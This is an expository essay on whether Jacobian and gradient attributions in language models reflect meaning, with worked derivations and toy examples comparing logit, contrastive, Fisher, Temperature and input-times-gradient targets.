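# Do Jacobian-Based Attributions in Language Models Reflect Meaning?

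## What a Jacobian attribution measures and what counts as faithful

A Jacobian-based attribution estimates how much each word in a text influenced what a language model predicted next. The method differentiates the model's output with respect to each input word and takes the size of the derivative as that word's influence. Researchers usually display the results as a heat map, with influential words shaded darker. They use these maps to debug predictions, look for bias, and check whether a model used the part of the context that a human reader would find relevant.

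A derivative, though, only measures how steeply an output responds to a small change in the input. Someone looking at a heat map usually wants to know whether the model used a word for its meaning. We need some formal tools to show how much these two things can differ.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. A transformer takes a stretch of text and assigns each entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Stanford course material (2025), the text is "So long and thanks for all", the vocabulary includes "aardvark" and "abaft", and the chosen continuation is "the".

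The computation starts by splitting the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model has a table with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and looks up the vector for each token in the text. This vector is the token's embedding, written $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. It has $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers, often a few thousand.

Each position then carries a vector, the residual stream, which begins as the embedding. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention, one part of the layer, moves information between positions. A causal mask limits each attention head to the current and earlier positions. The head computes weights over these positions that sum to one, then adds a weighted average of vectors from them to the residual stream. The other part of the layer, a small neural network, works on each position separately.

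After the last layer and a final rescaling, the vector at the last position is the final hidden state $y$. The next-token prediction comes entirely from this one vector. The unembedding matrix $W$, with one row for each vocabulary token, turns $y$ into a list of raw scores called logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$y = f(x_1, \dots, x_T), \qquad z = Wy, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

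If one token's logit is higher than another's by 1, that token is about 2.7 times as probable.

### The Jacobian and the influence score

For a function of one number, the derivative is a slope. Where the slope is 3, nudging the input by 0.01 moves the output by about 0.03. An embedding has $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers and so does the final hidden state, so there is a slope for every pairing of an input number with an output number. Together these slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian:

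$$J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \delta y \approx J_t\,\delta x_t$$

The approximation on the right holds for a small change $\delta x_t$ to the embedding of token $t$. Each input token has its own Jacobian matrix, which includes the token's influence on the prediction along every path through the heads and layers.

A Jacobian attribution is related to an attention map but differs from it. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared the two in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. For each token in 85 documents, they measured the attention it received, weighted by the size of what each head wrote from it, and the size of its Jacobians across all the predictions in the document. After they removed the effect of position, the average rank correlation was 0.635, so attention tracks the Jacobian only roughly.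 The Jacobian also exists for models without attention, such as Mamba, and can be taken with respect to vectors inside a model. The Jacobian lens, for example, averages such Jacobians over many texts to decode a hidden state into words. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) applies this lens to written reasoning.

A full Jacobian is too big to read. If $d_{\text{model}}$ is 2,048, each token gets a matrix with more than four million entries, and a heat map needs one number. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, get that number by choosing a direction $v$ in the space of the final hidden state to stand for the feature of the prediction they want to explain. Projecting the Jacobian onto $v$ gives a vector-Jacobian product, and its length is the influence score:

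$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert_2$$

For instance, if $v$ is the row of $W$ for "the", the score measures how sensitive the logit of "the" is to token $t$.

The score has an exact geometric reading. Suppose someone may change the embedding $x_t$ in any direction, but by no more than a small distance $\varepsilon$. To first order, the output moves along $v$ by $v^{\mathsf T} J_t\,\delta x_t$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps this at $\lVert v^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert_2$ times the length of $\delta x_t$, and the change reaches the cap when $\delta x_t$ points the same way as $v^{\mathsf T} J_t$. So

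$$\max_{\lVert \delta x_t \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} v^{\mathsf T} J_t\,\delta x_t = \varepsilon\,\lVert v^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert_2$$

The influence score is the largest effect that any tiny nudge of a given size could have.

Small numbers show how much rides on $v$. Take a model with only two dimensions and two input tokens:

$$J_a = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

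With $v = (1, 0)$, token $a$ scores 3 and token $b$ scores 0.5. With $v = (0, 1)$ and the same model and text, $a$ scores 0.1 and $b$ scores 2, so the ranking flips.

The projection also makes the method fast. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the derivative of a single output number with respect to every input in one backward pass. Since $v^{\mathsf T} y$ is a single number, one pass yields the scores for all the tokens. The full Jacobian needs a separate pass for each coordinate of $y$, so $d_{\text{model}}$ passes. Liu and colleagues timed the backward pass for an example at 0.027 seconds on one workstation graphics card, against 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. At that speed, 2,048 backward passes run one after another would take about 55 seconds.

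The score is a length, so it has no sign, and a token that raises the logit of "the" can score the same as one that lowers it. The nudge in the definition also doesn't correspond to a possible edit of the text, because the embedding table has one row per vocabulary token and a slightly shifted vector generally matches none of them. The direction in which the model is most sensitive does not have to point toward any other word.

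### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of a model's decision, such as a heat map, is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and the field still uses these terms. They worried about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. A persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model produced that forecast may be worse for the judge than no explanation.

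Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether a heat map looks right can only measure plausibility, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the map. Checking whether people perform better with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, and their accuracy improves, even though the highlighted tokens are chosen at random.

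The example is fictional, but real methods have failed in a similar way. The Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes a 2018 test in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputed the heat maps. One popular method, guided backpropagation, gave similar-looking maps for both networks, so the maps were not showing something the network had learned. Plain gradients passed the test. This counts in favour of derivatives but doesn't establish that they are faithful, because a score can change with the model's weights and still misdescribe what the model does.

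The punctuation example also shows that an attribution can look implausible and still be faithful, which matters more for language models. If the model relies on commas, a heat map full of commas is faithful, and a reader who dismisses it as noise is judging its plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it pointless to ask simply whether or not a method is faithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and someone will always find an input on which it is wrong. They called for measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, but left others to define the measure.

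### Agreement and validity

A more exact definition comes from the company Guide Labs, where Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tie faithfulness to interventions, meaning deliberate changes to the input or to something inside the model. One first names a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. The attribution is then faithful if it meets two conditions:

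- **Agreement.** The scores predict what the interventions do. If the scores imply that an intervention will change a logit by $\widehat{\Delta z}$ and the observed change is $\Delta z$, then $|\Delta z - \widehat{\Delta z}| \le \xi$.
- **Validity.** The interventions produce inputs that training prepared the model for, either because it trained on such inputs or because its developers explicitly regularised it for them.

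The second condition is there because a neural network produces an output for any input. If someone zeroes out half the embeddings in a sentence, the network still produces logits, but they show how it extrapolates to an off-distribution input, one unlike its training data. They may reveal little about the role those words had in the original sentence.

Madsen and colleagues argue that the usual methods each fail one of the conditions. Gradient methods fail agreement because a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while people care about the effect of removing or replacing a word, which is a large change. Perturbation methods measure that effect directly, but they fail validity because the standard stand-ins for a missing word (zero vectors, random tokens, arbitrary masks) are off-distribution.

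The derivative and the effect of removing an input can disagree even for a function of one variable. The function $\tanh(x)$ rises steeply near zero and then flattens out just below 1. At $x = 3$ its slope is about 0.01, so extrapolating linearly, setting $x$ to zero should lower the output by about 0.03. The actual drop is 0.995. Similarly, a token can have a tiny derivative and still be the reason for the prediction if it has pushed some part of the network into such a flat region.

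Guide Labs has a stake in the argument, since the paper presents Steerling-8B, a model the company trained with masked-out tokens so that a missing word would be a familiar input. The reasoning still seems right, but it shows only that ordinary training doesn't guarantee agreement. The paper itself acknowledges that gradients are a fair proxy where the model is close to linear over the range of changes that matters, and one has to measure whether a given model is.

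Agreement, as defined above, is hard to measure for two reasons. First, an influence score is a length, so it doesn't predict a logit change. When $v$ is the target token's row of $W$, the first-order forecast for swapping the embedding $x_t$ for another embedding $x'_t$ is $v^{\mathsf T} J_t\,(x'_t - x_t)$, and the score only limits how large that forecast can be. In practice, researchers test the weaker condition that removing the tokens with the highest scores hurts the prediction most. Second, these removal tests use the same interventions that fall short on validity, so when a gradient score and a removal test disagree, either could be wrong.

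A score is therefore faithful only with respect to some set of interventions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reach a similar view from a survey of 105 works. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading attributions, including gradients, as causal effects, whereas Liu and colleagues call their scores causal. Much of this conflict disappears once the intervention is specified. Because the model is a fixed function, a derivative gives the effect within the model of a tiny change to an embedding, but not the effect of changing the word.

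### Relying on a token without relying on its meaning

Suppose an attribution passes both conditions. It could still be silent about meaning, because models rely on tokens for other reasons.

*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to delete punctuation and function words (grammatical words such as "and" or "of") from test questions, but only where the deletion would not alter the meaning. Four open models then answered the trimmed questions from two benchmarks, one of academic multiple-choice questions and one that scatters facts through long distracting passages. Accuracy fell for all four models on both benchmarks. For example, Mistral-7B dropped from 37.3% to 31.2% on the long passages.

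Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's hidden states. The reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation marks, and worst from nouns. The models seem to store a summary of the preceding text at a comma's position. If so, a high score for the comma would be correct but would have little to do with the comma's own meaning.

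Removing small words also makes text slightly unnatural, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy. Models also differ in how much they rely on such tokens. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports layer-by-layer interventions on punctuation tokens. These tokens were both necessary and sufficient for preserving performance in several layers of GPT-2, much less so in DeepSeek, and not at all in Gemma.

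The first token is a starker case because it is the usual attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention but contributes little content. In many models, it is a special marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to this marker on a typical prompt. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add. In one head they examined, the vector read from the marker was very small, so attending to it had almost no effect. The first position suits this role because the causal mask lets every later position attend to it but prevents attention from updating it with information from any other token (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025).

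Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters to test how much a model can depend on the marker. One model was trained with the marker always at the start of its context. When they removed the marker at test time, the sink vanished and the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, rose from about 15 to about 1,900. Another model, trained without a fixed marker, formed its sink on whichever token came first. Its loss was 2.69 with a marker added in front and 2.70 without.

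The marker is the same in front of every text, so its identity carries no information about any particular text. An attribution that ranked it highest for the first model would be faithful to the removal but wouldn't help someone who wanted to know which words mattered for their meaning. The marker's position may still hold useful information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent analysis for the claim that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. The experiment also has a problem with the validity condition, because the first model was never trained on contexts without the marker. The loss of 7.56 therefore shows that the model breaks when the marker is missing, but it is a poor estimate of what the marker contributes to an ordinary prediction.

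Madsen and colleagues make a related distinction in their framework between causal and semantic faithfulness. Their example is an internal variable labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. The score may predict exactly what happens when someone edits the variable, even though the label misdescribes what it encodes.

### Three claims to keep apart

A dark patch on a heat map can support any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a model might predict "Paris" for the prompt "The capital of France is", and the map might highlight "France".

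1. **The model is sensitive to this token.** A tiny nudge to the embedding of "France" can move the prediction. The Jacobian measures this directly.
2. **The model depends on this token.** Removing "France", or putting some neutral filler in its place, changes the prediction by a good deal. To find out, one has to make the change and run the model again.
3. **The model depends on what this token means.** Changing the meaning while holding form and position fixed changes the prediction to match. Put "Italy" where "France" was, and the answer should become "Rome". Two texts that differ in one meaningful word like this are a minimal pair.

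Sensitivity at a point doesn't determine how much the output depends on the input. On the plateau of $\tanh$, the slope is almost zero, but the output still depends on the input. The function $0.1\sin(100x)$ has a slope of 10 at $x = 0$, but no change to $x$ from there moves the output by more than 0.1.

Dependence on meaning is harder to establish than either, and knowing the type of word isn't enough. "France" is a content word, but a model could be responding only to the presence of a capitalised noun in that slot. A high score on a function word might reflect meaning, since replacing "and" with "or" in a contract changes who owes what.

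## Choosing what part of the prediction to explain

The direction $v$ in the influence score depends on the attribution target, which is the part of the prediction we want to explain. Possible targets include one word's logit, a comparison between two words, the whole distribution and the model's confidence.

We can compare the options using a small constructed model. Its vocabulary is "left", "right" and "straight", its hidden state has two coordinates, and the rows of its unembedding matrix are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose that on some prompt it gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.45 each and "straight" 0.10. Because "left" and "right" are equally likely, the first coordinate of $y$ is 0. The second is $\ln(0.10/0.45) \approx -1.50$, so $y = (0, -1.50)$. Suppose also that the prompt contains the tokens $a$ and $b$ from the earlier example, with Jacobians $J_a = \mathrm{diag}(3,\,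 0.1)$ and $J_b = \mathrm{diag}(0.5,\, 2)$.

### One word's logit

The simplest target is the logit of one word, with that word's row of $W$, written $w_{\text{target}}$, as the direction $v$. Liu and colleagues call this score Semantic Scope:

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert w_{\text{target}}^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert_2$$

They use it to trace where a particular word came from. For instructions written like a system prompt, LLaMA-3.2 1B's logit for "truthful" depended most on the input word "deceive", and its logit for "nice" depended most on "argue". Both results are plausible, but that doesn't make them faithful. Despite its name, the score doesn't show whether a token affected the logit through the token's meaning.

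Logits are a problematic target because their gradients can change while the model's predictions stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, even if that amount varies with the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that replacing every logit $z_i$ with $z_i + g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is any function of the input, preserves the predictions but adds $\nabla g(x)$ to each logit's gradient. One can therefore give a classifier almost any logit heat map without changing its behaviour. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes such a modification for an image classifier. It added ten times the summed activity at one corner of the network's last pooling layer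 to every logit, so the logit gradients gained a term for that corner while the output probabilities stayed the same.

In a language model, adding one vector $c$ to every row of $W$ raises every logit by $c^{\mathsf T} y$, so the probabilities don't change. Take $c = (0, 5)$ in the three-word model. The row for "left" becomes $(1, 5)$, and the probabilities are still 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. But the Semantic Scope scores for "left" rise from 3 to 3.04 for token $a$ and from 0.5 to 10.01 for token $b$.

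None of this shows that trained models have a large common part in their logits. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that logit gradients usually look orderly, since the predictions don't require them to. But a token can get a high Semantic Scope score by raising every logit by the same amount, which has no effect on the prediction, and readers can't tell from the heat map alone when this has happened.

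### Log-probabilities and contrasts

The log-probability of a word doesn't have this problem. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

$$\nabla_y \log p_t = w_t - \sum_j p_j w_j = (1 - p_t)\Big(w_t - \sum_{s \ne t} \alpha_s w_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $t$ is the target word and the weights $\alpha_s$ sum to one. The gradient depends on the difference between the target's row and an average of the other rows, in which more likely words have more weight, so anything common to all the rows cancels. The factor $1 - p_t$ makes every score small when the model is nearly certain of the target, but it is the same for every input token, so it doesn't affect their ranking within one prediction. Differentiating the probability itself multiplies every score by $p_t$, which doesn't change that ranking either.

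Experiments on image classifiers show that explaining the probability instead of the logit can change the result. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated a test that shifts an image's pixels slightly along a gradient. Across nine networks, following the logit's gradient raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the accuracy. They also took bird photographs for which a network gave substantial probability to two species, and used a method called GradCAM to find the regions that favoured the less likely one. Blurring everything else raised that species' share of the pair's combined probability from 28.8% to 46.1% when GradCAM was applied to the logit, and to 75.9% when it was applied to the probability.

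Logits can still be the better target. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports tests on image models with a planted trigger, so the correct region is known in advance. Gradient methods gave markedly different results for logits and probabilities, and they located the trigger better when applied to logits.

An average over all the alternatives is still a broad comparison. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) instead asked why a model chose one word rather than another particular word, which they called the foil. In the notation used here, the target is the difference between two logits:

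$$v = w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{foil}}$$

Their example is GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary gradient method, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding, usually puts the most weight on the last word before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. When the method was applied to the model's preference for "barking" over "crying", it highlighted "dog", and for "barking" over "walking", it highlighted "stop". Comparing two words cancels the evidence that favours both equally, including their shared grammar.

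Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. Rules identified the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores agreed with these rules better overall than the ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random numbers. This test assumes that the models rely on the same words that the rules identify. Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely. Accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation, 64.0% with the ordinary gradient map and 65.6% with the contrastive one. The gain is modest, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it is not evidence of faithfulness.

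Finding a suitable foil is difficult in practice. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain benchmark failures of small Qwen3 models by contrasting the first wrong token with a correct alternative. Their target was the same logit difference that contrastive gradient methods use, but they propagated it back through the network by a method other than the plain gradient. They accepted a foil only if substituting it put the answer back on track and the model had preferred the wrong token by more than one logit. They found suitable pairs for 40.7% of the failures in mathematics, about 20% in instruction following and in coding, and 17.0% in long agentic tasks.

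One failure did have a clean pair of tokens to compare. Asked for a travel itinerary without any commas, the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote a comma where " and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in that model, but it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model. A map of the comma's logit alone would have mixed the instruction's effect with the ordinary reasons for a comma at that point.

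### The whole distribution

Often there is no single word to explain, because several continuations would do. The natural question is then how far a token can move the entire distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the original probabilities $q$ and the probabilities $p$ after a nudge:

$$D = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Differentiating the divergence $D$ as before would give every token a score of zero. The derivative of $D$ with respect to the logit $z_i$ is $p_i - q_i$, an identity that *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) proves in an appendix, and $p$ equals $q$ before any nudge. The derivatives are all zero there because $D$ is never negative and equals zero at the original input, which makes that input a minimum.

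The useful information is in how steeply the valley curves. Differentiating $p - q$ once more gives the curvature with respect to the logits, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T}$, and substituting $z = Wy$ turns this into the Fisher information matrix for the hidden state:

$$F = W^{\mathsf T}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T}\big)W$$

To get from the hidden state back to the embedding $x_t$, Liu and colleagues apply the chain rule for second derivatives, which has two terms:

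$$\nabla^2_{x_t} D = J_t^{\mathsf T} F J_t + \sum_k \frac{\partial D}{\partial y_k}\,\nabla^2_{x_t} y_k$$

The second term contains the curvature of the network itself, which would be very expensive to compute. But each part of it is multiplied by a first derivative of $D$, and those are all zero at the original input. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is therefore exactly $J_t^{\mathsf T} F J_t$ at that point, and for a small nudge $\delta$

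$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} J_t^{\mathsf T} F J_t\,\delta$$

This is exact only for the curvature at the original input. For larger changes, such as replacing a word, the network's own curvature matters again.

There is an easier way to read $F$. It is the covariance matrix of the rows of $W$ when one draws words with their predicted probabilities. Its leading eigenvector $u_1$ is the direction along which the likely next words differ most. Fisher Scope uses this direction:

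$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert u_1^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert_2$$

If only two words have non-negligible probability, $F$ reduces to $p(1-p)(w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^{\mathsf T}$, and $u_1$ points along the difference between their rows. Fisher Scope then gives the same ranking as a contrast between the two words, but the user doesn't have to choose a foil.

In the three-word model, the average row is $0.45\,(1,0) + 0.45\,(-1,0) + 0.10\,(0,1) = (0,\, 0.10)$, so

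$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading direction is $(1, 0)$, the axis that separates "left" from "right". Moving $y$ by 0.1 along it changes their probabilities from 0.45 each to about 0.495 and 0.405, a divergence of 0.0045. The same step along the other axis produces about a tenth of that divergence. Fisher Scope scores token $a$ at 3 and token $b$ at 0.5.

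Fisher Scope loses information by keeping only one direction. The average divergence over random nudges of a fixed small size is proportional to the trace of $J_t^{\mathsf T} F J_t$, which adds up the contributions $\lambda_i \lVert u_i^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert_2^2$ of all the eigenvectors, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue of $u_i$. For token $b$, the trace is 0.585, and 0.36 of it comes from the direction that Fisher Scope drops. In an earlier version of their method, Liu and colleagues used the full trace, which took 153 seconds of processor time for one French sentence, compared with 1.4 seconds for Temperature Scope. The single-direction version needs one backward pass once $u_1$ is known, and adding more directions barely improved its results in their removal tests.

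One can also measure the shift in the distribution directly by masking a token and computing the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* combines this measure with second-derivative scores. Masking captures the effect of a large change to the input, but it raises the validity problem again.

### Confidence

Sometimes the question is how sure the model is, whatever it is predicting. Liu and colleagues split the hidden state into a length and a direction, $y = \beta\hat y$ with $\beta = \lVert y \rVert_2$, so that

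$$p_i \propto e^{\beta \hat z_i}, \qquad \hat z = W\hat y$$

The length $\beta$ acts as an inverse temperature. Increasing it while holding the direction fixed makes the distribution more peaked without changing the order of the words. The gradient of $\lVert y \rVert_2$ with respect to $y$ is $\hat y$, which gives Temperature Scope:

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert \hat y^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert_2$$

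The link to uncertainty goes through the entropy $H$, which is zero when one word has all the probability and largest when all words are equally likely. Write $Z = \sum_j e^{\beta \hat z_j}$ and let $\mathbb{E}$ and $\mathrm{Var}$ be the average and variance under $p$. Then $H = \log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat z]$. If $\hat z$ stays fixed, the derivative of $\log Z$ is $\mathbb{E}[\hat z]$ and the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[\hat z]$ is $\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)$, so

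$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)$$

A longer hidden state thus means lower entropy, unless all the logits are equal.

In the three-word model, $\hat y = (0, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the Fisher direction. Lengthening $y$ by 0.1 cuts the probability of "straight" from 0.100 to 0.091 and leaves "left" and "right" tied. The two targets rank the tokens in opposite orders:

| Target | $v$ | Token $a$ | Token $b$ |
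|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "left" (Semantic Scope) | $(1, 0)$ | 3 | 0.5 |
| Logit of "straight" (Semantic Scope) | $(0, 1)$ | 0.1 | 2 |
| Log-probability of "left" | $(1, -0.10)$ | 3.00 | 0.54 |
| "left" minus "right" | $(2, 0)$ | 6 | 1 |
| Fisher Scope | $(1, 0)$ | 3 | 0.5 |
| Temperature Scope | $(0, -1)$ | 0.1 | 2 |

Token $a$ decides which way to turn, and token $b$ affects whether the model rules out going straight. Neither ranking is wrong.

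Requiring $\hat z$ to stay fixed is a strong condition, because a small change to an embedding generally changes the hidden state's direction as well as its length. The full gradient of the entropy with respect to $y$ is $-Fy$, which is parallel to $\hat y$ only when $y$ is an eigenvector of $F$. It is an eigenvector in the three-word model, but there is no reason to expect this in a real model.

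The final rescaling creates a further problem. In LLaMA models, it divides the hidden vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If the gains were all equal, $\lVert y \rVert_2$ would be practically the same for every input, and Temperature Scope would give every token a score of about zero. The gains differ, so the length varies. But interpretability researchers often move the gains into $W$, which leaves every prediction unchanged and makes all the scores about zero.

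Some neurons adjust a model's confidence through this rescaling. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and other models that write almost entirely into directions that $W$ nearly ignores. These neurons lengthen the hidden vector, so the rescaling shrinks its other components and therefore the logits. The model becomes less certain but mostly predicts the same word. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. After the rescaling, this adjustment is largely a change in the direction of $y$, so a score based on the length of $y$ could miss much of it.

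Temperature Scope still does well in removal tests, so $\hat y$ is evidently a useful direction. For a question strictly about uncertainty, though, differentiating the entropy itself would be safer. This also takes one backward pass, and the result doesn't depend on where one puts the gains.

### Matching the target to the question

Liu and colleagues recommend Fisher Scope for translation. A sentence usually has several acceptable translations, so the logit of the word in the reference translation is a somewhat arbitrary target. When LLaMA-3.2 translated short passages, Fisher Scope traced each translated word mainly to the corresponding word or words in the source.

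But the covariance reading of $F$ suggests a limit to Fisher Scope. If the source determines the meaning and the model's uncertainty is only between two phrasings, the leading direction separates the phrasings. Fisher Scope would then highlight whatever affects the choice of phrasing, and the source word that determines the meaning might score low. A contrast with a word that means something else would work better for finding that source word.

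Liu and colleagues also studied forecasting. They gave LLaMA-3.2 a series of two-digit numbers separated by commas and examined which earlier numbers shaped its next prediction. The model spread its probability in a bell shape over about 20 numbers. In one example the true next value was 84, but a map for the logit of "84" covers only one of many reasonable answers. Fisher Scope gave weak scores to the early part of the series. Liu and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic explanation, that this is because the method covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that aren't numbers, for which the early context hardly matters.

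They prefer Temperature Scope here for a reason specific to numbers. If the normalised logit falls with the square of the distance from a central value $\mu$, so that $\hat z(n) = -b(n - \mu)^2 + \text{const}$, the forecast is a Gaussian with variance $1/(2\beta b)$, and its width depends only on $\beta$ when $b$ is fixed.

In the resulting maps for the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of the atmosphere whose path keeps returning to similar shapes, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. On Brownian motion, a random walk, the scores rose toward the end of the series. They also spiked on chance resemblances, such as a sudden drop around position 100 that looked like another just before the cutoff at position 360. Liu and colleagues compare this to an amateur trader who sees patterns in random price movements. They attribute high scores at the very start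 of the series to the attention sink, which does not depend on the numbers there.

These maps explain the width of the forecast, but a reader may want to know which numbers pushed the forecast up or down. That depends on the centre $\mu$, which can move without any change in $\beta$. A better target for that question is the expected value $m = \sum_i p_i n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number that token $i$ stands for and the probabilities cover only number tokens. Its direction is $v = \sum_i p_i (n_i - m)\, w_i$, and its map also takes a single backward pass.

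All of these targets concern a single next token, but an answer may contain hundreds. *DeltaTrace* (2026) targets the score of a whole stored answer, or of a chosen span within it, and measures how much that score falls when parts of the prompt are masked. The gradient equivalent is to add up the log-probabilities of the span's tokens and differentiate the sum. Such a broad target has the same weakness that Yin and Neubig found in single logits. Most tokens in a fluent answer serve grammar and phrasing, so including them all in the sum may obscure the evidence for the few that carry the substance.

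## Choosing how to take the derivative

After choosing a target, a practitioner must also choose how to differentiate it. The influence score is the length of the gradient at the original text. Other methods multiply the gradient by the embedding, average it over a series of altered inputs, or change the rules of backpropagation. These methods can rank the tokens of one text differently for the same model and target because they estimate different things.

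Let $F$ be the target, such as one word's logit, as a function of all the embeddings $X = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, and let $g_t = \nabla_{x_t} F$ be its gradient with respect to the embedding of token $t$. For a target direction $v$, this gradient is $J_t^{\mathsf T} v$.

### The length of the gradient

The simplest score is $\lVert g_t \rVert_2$, which takes one backward pass. To first order, adding a vector $\delta$ to the embedding changes the target by

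$$g_t^{\mathsf T}\delta = \lVert g_t \rVert_2\, \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The score describes the worst case that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows, in which the cosine is 1.

A word swap moves the embedding in one direction, whose cosine with the gradient may be close to zero. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.022$ with the gradient, so the worst nudge moves the target about 45 times as far as a typical random nudge of the same size. The differences between real word embeddings aren't random, so the cosine for an actual swap could be much larger, but the score doesn't include that cosine.

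This can reverse a ranking. Suppose token $a$ has gradient $(3, 0)$ and token $b$ has gradient $(1, 1)$, so their scores are 3 and 1.41. Suppose also that the natural replacement for $a$ differs from it by $(0.1, 2)$, and the one for $b$ differs by $(1.5, 1.5)$. The first-order forecasts for the two swaps are then 0.3 and 3.

Even a forecast in the right direction is only linear, which Liu and colleagues list among the limitations of their method.

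The length of the gradient also depends on the length of the embedding. Most current models normalise the vector at each position before passing it to a layer, which mostly removes its length. If a token's embedding were half as long, the layer would receive the same normalised vector, but a change of a given size to the embedding would shift that vector about twice as far. So a token can get a higher score along this path just because its embedding is short.

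### Input times gradient

Multiplying the gradient by the embedding corrects for this. In its usual form, the score is the dot product

$$x_t^{\mathsf T} g_t = \sum_k x_{t,k}\, g_{t,k}$$

This is a first-order estimate of how much the target would fall if the embedding were zero. It takes no more computation than the gradient norm, and its sign separates tokens that raise the target from tokens that lower it. With another vector $b$ as the baseline, $(x_t - b)^{\mathsf T} g_t$ estimates the drop from replacing the embedding with $b$. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a modified gradient method, uses the embedding of a space as the baseline.

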